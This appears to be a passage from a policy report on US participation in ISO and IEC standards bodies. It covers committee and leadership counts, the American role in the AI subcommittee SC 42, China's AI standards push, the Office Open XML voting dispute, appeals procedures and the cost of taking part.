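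Appeals also take a different route, from the US TAG to the Technical Management Committee, then to the USNC Council, and finally to the ANSI Appeals Board. At both the committee and the Council, the appellant has 21 days to file and the other side has 21 days to respond. The hearing needs at least 21 days' notice, and the decision must follow within 42 days. Each of these two stages can take 105 days or more.

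The original decision stands during an appeal unless the appeals panel suspends it. A party that wants a suspension has one week to explain on a single page why the case is extraordinary, and the other side then has a week to answer.

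## What the record of participation and disputed votes shows

Public records show clearly which committees the United States joins and runs, but they contain much less about how the US TAGs vote. An old dispute over a Microsoft file format shows how a US position can form when large companies disagree.

### Committees joined and committees run

In March 2025 the United States took part in 562 ISO committees and subcommittees, fewer than any other large member, according to *China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael. The first two columns below are Clingendael's figures. The third, from ISO (2024), counts convenorships, the leadership of the working groups where experts draft standards.

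| Country | Committees joined, March 2025 | Secretariats, March 2025 | Convenorships, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 | 292 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 | 367 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 | 229 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 | 228 |
| France | 651 | 82 | 220 |
| United States | 562 | 92 | 416 |

The United States joins fewer committees than its rivals, but it looks much stronger on leadership and runs more of the drafting than any of them. At the end of 2023 it held 93 secretariats and 416 convenorships, a total of 509 positions, compared with 500 for Germany and 373 for China.

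The trend in secretariats is less favorable to the United States, which held 103 in both 2019 and 2020, according to ISO. By 2022 it held 92, and the number has stayed at about that level since. SESEC's *Participation in ISO*, from a European standards office in China, gives a figure of 139 for 2020, but this conflicts with ISO's count, and the intended year is probably 2000. China had 6 secretariats in 2000 and 90 in March 2025, and may have overtaken the United States by now. The U.S. decline also counts against ANSI in the ranking for the ISO Council.

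ANSI's *U.S. Secretariats* gives a higher total than ISO, at more than 100 ISO and joint ISO/IEC secretariats, but lists only 84 outside JTC 1. The United States would need to run at least 17 of JTC 1's committees to make up the difference. JTC 1 has only 24 subcommittees, so ISO's lower figures seem more reliable.

The United States has held its position better in IEC than in ISO. It had 27 IEC secretariats in 2021 and still had 27 in 2024, when Germany had 38 and China 15, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian study. China had only 6 in 2012. Cause IQ's *Program areas at ANSI*, an undated third-party profile, lists more than 720 American P-memberships across ISO and IEC. Subtracting the 562 in ISO leaves roughly 160 in IEC, which has 216 committees and subcommittees, though the two figures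 may come from different years. China was a P-member of 195 of those IEC committees and subcommittees.

### Committees with no American group

At least 170 active ISO committees and subcommittees had no US membership in October 2025, based on ANSI's roster of US TAGs, *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). This is consistent with ANSI's *U.S. Representation in ISO*, which reports US participation in 79% of active committees.

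Many of these gaps probably matter little to the United States, such as the lack of a US group for cork, martial arts or the water resistance of watches. But there is also no US group for concrete, solar energy, surgical instruments, sustainable finance or risk management. The risk management committee is responsible for ISO 31000, which Australia and Canada defended in their 2026 appeal. The United States would normally have no vote on a revision of ISO 31000 unless someone set up a US TAG first.

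A country can also lose its say by leaving a committee shortly before an important ballot. The United States was a P-member of TC 154, which deals with documents and data in commerce, until it withdrew in 2025, according to ISO/TC 154's *ANSI*. The committee then voted on whether to start a standard for digital product passports, which are electronic records of details such as a product's materials and origin. The boards of ISO/IEC decided that the project, if approved, would move to a new joint committee with a German secretariat. The United States can still join that committee, but it had no vote on whether to start the work.

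### What these numbers leave out

A country can join a committee without doing much in it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members at its May plenary in São Paulo, about half of the 49 the committee had in 2025. In these totals, a country that sends five experts counts the same as one that sends a single observer who never speaks.

The totals also don't show who employs the experts. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of an American company with engineers in several countries, who could each take part through a different national member. The company might then have more influence than some countries, and none of it would show up in the American figures.

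ISO doesn't publish voting patterns in a form that lets researchers measure each country's influence, and the study recommends that it release more voting data. Without that data, the best evidence available is which countries hold secretariats and convenorships, but this measures a country's opportunity to influence standards more than the results it gets.

### The American role in AI standards

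The United States has held the main administrative posts in SC 42, JTC 1's subcommittee on artificial intelligence, from the start. JTC 1 proposed the subcommittee at a 2017 plenary in Vladivostok and appointed Wael Diab, an American delegate, as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. ANSI supplied the committee manager, Heather Benko. It still holds the secretariat, and Diab's term runs until the end of 2027, according to ISO. SC 42 now has more than 50 participating countries.

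Diab's case shows why nationality can be misleading. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) lists his employer as Futurewei Technologies, the American research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. The rules allow this, but a table of leadership positions by country would count him as American.

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) administers the US group for SC 42, the AI subcommittee. INCITS is part of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. The SC 42 group has no accreditation of its own and reports to the US TAG for JTC 1, which INCITS also administers. ANSI told administrators in December 2025 that it asks for annual compliance forms only from separately accredited groups, so it gets its information about the SC 42 group mostly through the JTC 1 TAG.

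ANSI's roster names the Administrator but not the group's members, their interest categories or the fees. An outsider who wants to know whether AI developers in the group outnumber the people affected by their products has to ask INCITS for the members and categories, which the disclosure rule allows.

Individual American votes in SC 42 are also hard to trace. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes only the exceptions to unanimous agreement. This makes sense for a committee that works by consensus, but it leaves out most of the bargaining, which happens before the resolutions are taken.

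The clearest documented American proposal in this area is one level up: ANSI's nomination of Laura Lindsay as the next chair of JTC 1. Lindsay works for Microsoft, and the current chair, Phil Wennblom, was listed under Intel when he left ANSI's board at the end of 2025, according to ANSI (2025). Both the current chair and the nominee therefore come from large American technology companies. Few smaller companies could afford to pay a senior employee to spend years on this work.

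### China's 78 AI standards

In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

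A country that leads a project has usually proposed it and supplied the project leader. The leader organizes the drafting, often starting from a text the country has already written, and works through other countries' comments. The first draft matters a lot because the other experts spend most of their time amending it. But the leader has no extra vote, other countries' experts can rewrite the text, and it must pass the same ballots as any other draft.

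The 78 aren't all published standards, either. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026), a Chinese report on the same announcement, includes a smart-city project that has only just been approved to start. The strongest example is a published standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality for AI. Fan Kefeng, vice president of the state-run China Electronics Standardization Institute, said European Union bodies had adopted it as a technical reference for checking AI systems' compliance. His institute has an obvious interest in the claim, but if it is true, a Chinese-led standard is already affecting how companies show that they meet European requirements.

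There doesn't seem to be an equivalent American count of AI projects, so the 29 foundational standards can't show that China leads more of this work than the United States. They do show that China plays a large part despite the American secretariat. ISO/IEC 5259-4 came out of SC 42, which ANSI administers.

China's effort extends well beyond AI. *2026年1月至9月我国牵头制定国际标准220项* (Li, 2026) reports that China led 220 ISO and IEC standards and made 318 new proposals in the first nine months of 2026. It also sends large teams. At JTC 1's plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, 29 of the roughly 100 delegates were Chinese, and Fan led them, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. Host countries can usually fill seats more easily, but the delegation also secured a new group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modeled on the brain), which JTC 1 renewed the following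 May.

### The fight over Office Open XML

The best-known dispute over a US position concerned Office Open XML, the format behind Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted it in December 2006 and submitted the roughly 6,000-page text to JTC 1 under a fast-track procedure as DIS 29500. Microsoft and its supporters wanted an open, documented version of the format that most offices already used. IBM and other opponents argued that the draft was too long to review properly and that ISO already had a standard for the same job, the OpenDocument Format.

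INCITS had to decide the American position, and V1, its technical group on document formats, reviewed the draft. V1's voting membership more than doubled in the months before its July 2007 decision, and opponents complained that many of the newcomers were Microsoft's business partners. Even so, V1 did not reach the two-thirds vote it needed to recommend approval.

The decision then went to INCITS's Executive Board, which had different members, including large technology companies and government agencies. A first attempt to approve the draft narrowly failed there too. The board later agreed to approve it with comments, and the United States cast that vote in September 2007.

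The draft failed internationally. Delegates at a ballot resolution meeting in Geneva in February 2008 went through the proposed changes, and countries then had a month to reconsider their votes. The United States kept its yes vote, several other countries switched to yes, and the draft passed.

| Test | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favor | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
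| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | No more than a quarter |

The American vote didn't decide either round. If the US had voted no in 2008, the draft would still have passed, with 23 of 32 P-members in favor (about 72%) and 11 of 71 votes against (about 15%). The companies fought hard over the American position, perhaps because they expected other countries to pay attention to it.

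The dispute exposed a weakness in the balance rule: interest categories describe what a member does, but not whose success it depends on. A software consultant, a reseller and a corporate customer might count as three interests and still all want Microsoft to win. Adding them could make a group look more balanced while making the result more predictable.

But the newcomers didn't get their way in V1. The two-thirds requirement restrained them more than the balance rule did. It's hard to see how ANSI could have kept them out without giving up open membership, since they had a material interest in the format. The opposition had a stake too, since IBM sold products that used the rival format.

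ANSI's current rules would still allow a similar surge, because they set no numerical standard for balance and rely on someone to complain. The rule on disclosing individual members' sponsors would not reveal an ordinary business partnership between two companies. The American group for JTC 1's subcommittee on document formats does have a new administrator. It is now separately accredited under the National Information Standards Organization, according to ANSI's roster. INCITS still administers the group for JTC 1 itself.

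### Appeals

After the 2008 vote, the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the handling of DIS 29500. The technical boards of ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals that August. The appeals delayed publication of the standard by a few months, to November.

US TAGs produce more than 5,000 positions a year on ballots and other committee business, according to Cause IQ, but no decision by the ExSC or the ANSI Appeals Board in a dispute over a US TAG seems to be readily available. Groups may settle most complaints early, or people with good complaints may give up because appeals take so long. Outsiders can't tell which is more common without published decisions.

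The people who hear such cases mostly come from the standards field. In 2026 the chair of the ExSC works for the Consumer Technology Association, and the chair of the Appeals Board works for ASIS, an association of security professionals. Both organizations write standards. Their staff know the rules well, but a small company complaining about a trade association may wonder how sympathetic they will be.

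### Who can afford to take part

Critics often say the American system favors large companies, and the amount of work involved makes this hard to dispute. ISO's committees and working groups held 7,879 meetings in 2023, with about 43 in progress on an average working day. A small company may struggle to follow one project, let alone the dozens that a company with a standards department can follow.

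ANSI answers by pointing to its rules on open membership and fee reductions. Travel is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. According to ISO, participants could attend 89% of its 2023 meetings online. But neither the rules nor online meetings help much with the biggest cost, the salary of an expert who spends weeks a year on drafts. The United States Studies Centre suggests clarifying that standards work qualifies for research and development tax credits. That would help small companies that pay tax, but not consumer groups or most universities, for which the Centre proposes a separate review of incentives.

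Consumer groups have particular difficulty paying for delegates, because the benefits of a better standard are spread across millions of people who each have little reason to contribute. ANSI has a Consumer Interest Forum, whose chair represents consumers, but none of the 15 directors-at-large ANSI announced for 2026 came from a consumer advocacy group. The closest was an official from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. This is only indirect evidence about the US TAGs, where the votes on standards take place, but it suggests that public officials often have to stand in for consumers. If agencies cut back on standards work, consumers could lose much of the representation they have.

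### Whether a private system can keep up with China

The other common criticism is that a system relying on volunteers and private money can't match a government-backed one. China's member in ISO and IEC is a state agency. According to Clingendael, China's central and regional governments pay companies that lead the development of standards, and about 870 Chinese committees follow the work of ISO and IEC. European and other participants also told Clingendael that China sometimes persuades other countries to vote with it, although the rules don't allow countries to align their votes.

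ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, defended the American approach at a think-tank event in October 2026. According to the summary in CSIS's *Standards and Statecraft*, keeping American leadership in standards "requires playing the long game". On this view, experts who stay in a field for decades and earn other countries' trust matter more than a burst of government money.

Chinese payments for leading projects reward quantity, and practitioners told Clingendael that the volume of Chinese submissions can slow committees down without adding much technical quality. Since 2018, China has given companies a larger role because they have the expertise that modern standards need. This gives some support to the American view that industry should do the drafting, though Beijing has kept overall control.

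China's influence also seems smaller than its activity would suggest. According to the United States Studies Centre, a study that the US government commissioned at Congress's request found only a minimal increase in the effective influence of state-backed Chinese participants in ISO and IEC. The Centre's own analysis found that China still held fewer leadership positions than its patents and scientific papers would predict. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84% of ISO's leadership positions in 2023.

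The government study described the situation in 2022, and China has since added secretariats and many new projects. A long-term strategy also requires someone to keep carrying it out, and foreign subsidies don't explain why no American organization runs a group on solar energy or concrete. ANSI can't make companies pay for such a group, though it can invite them to form one.
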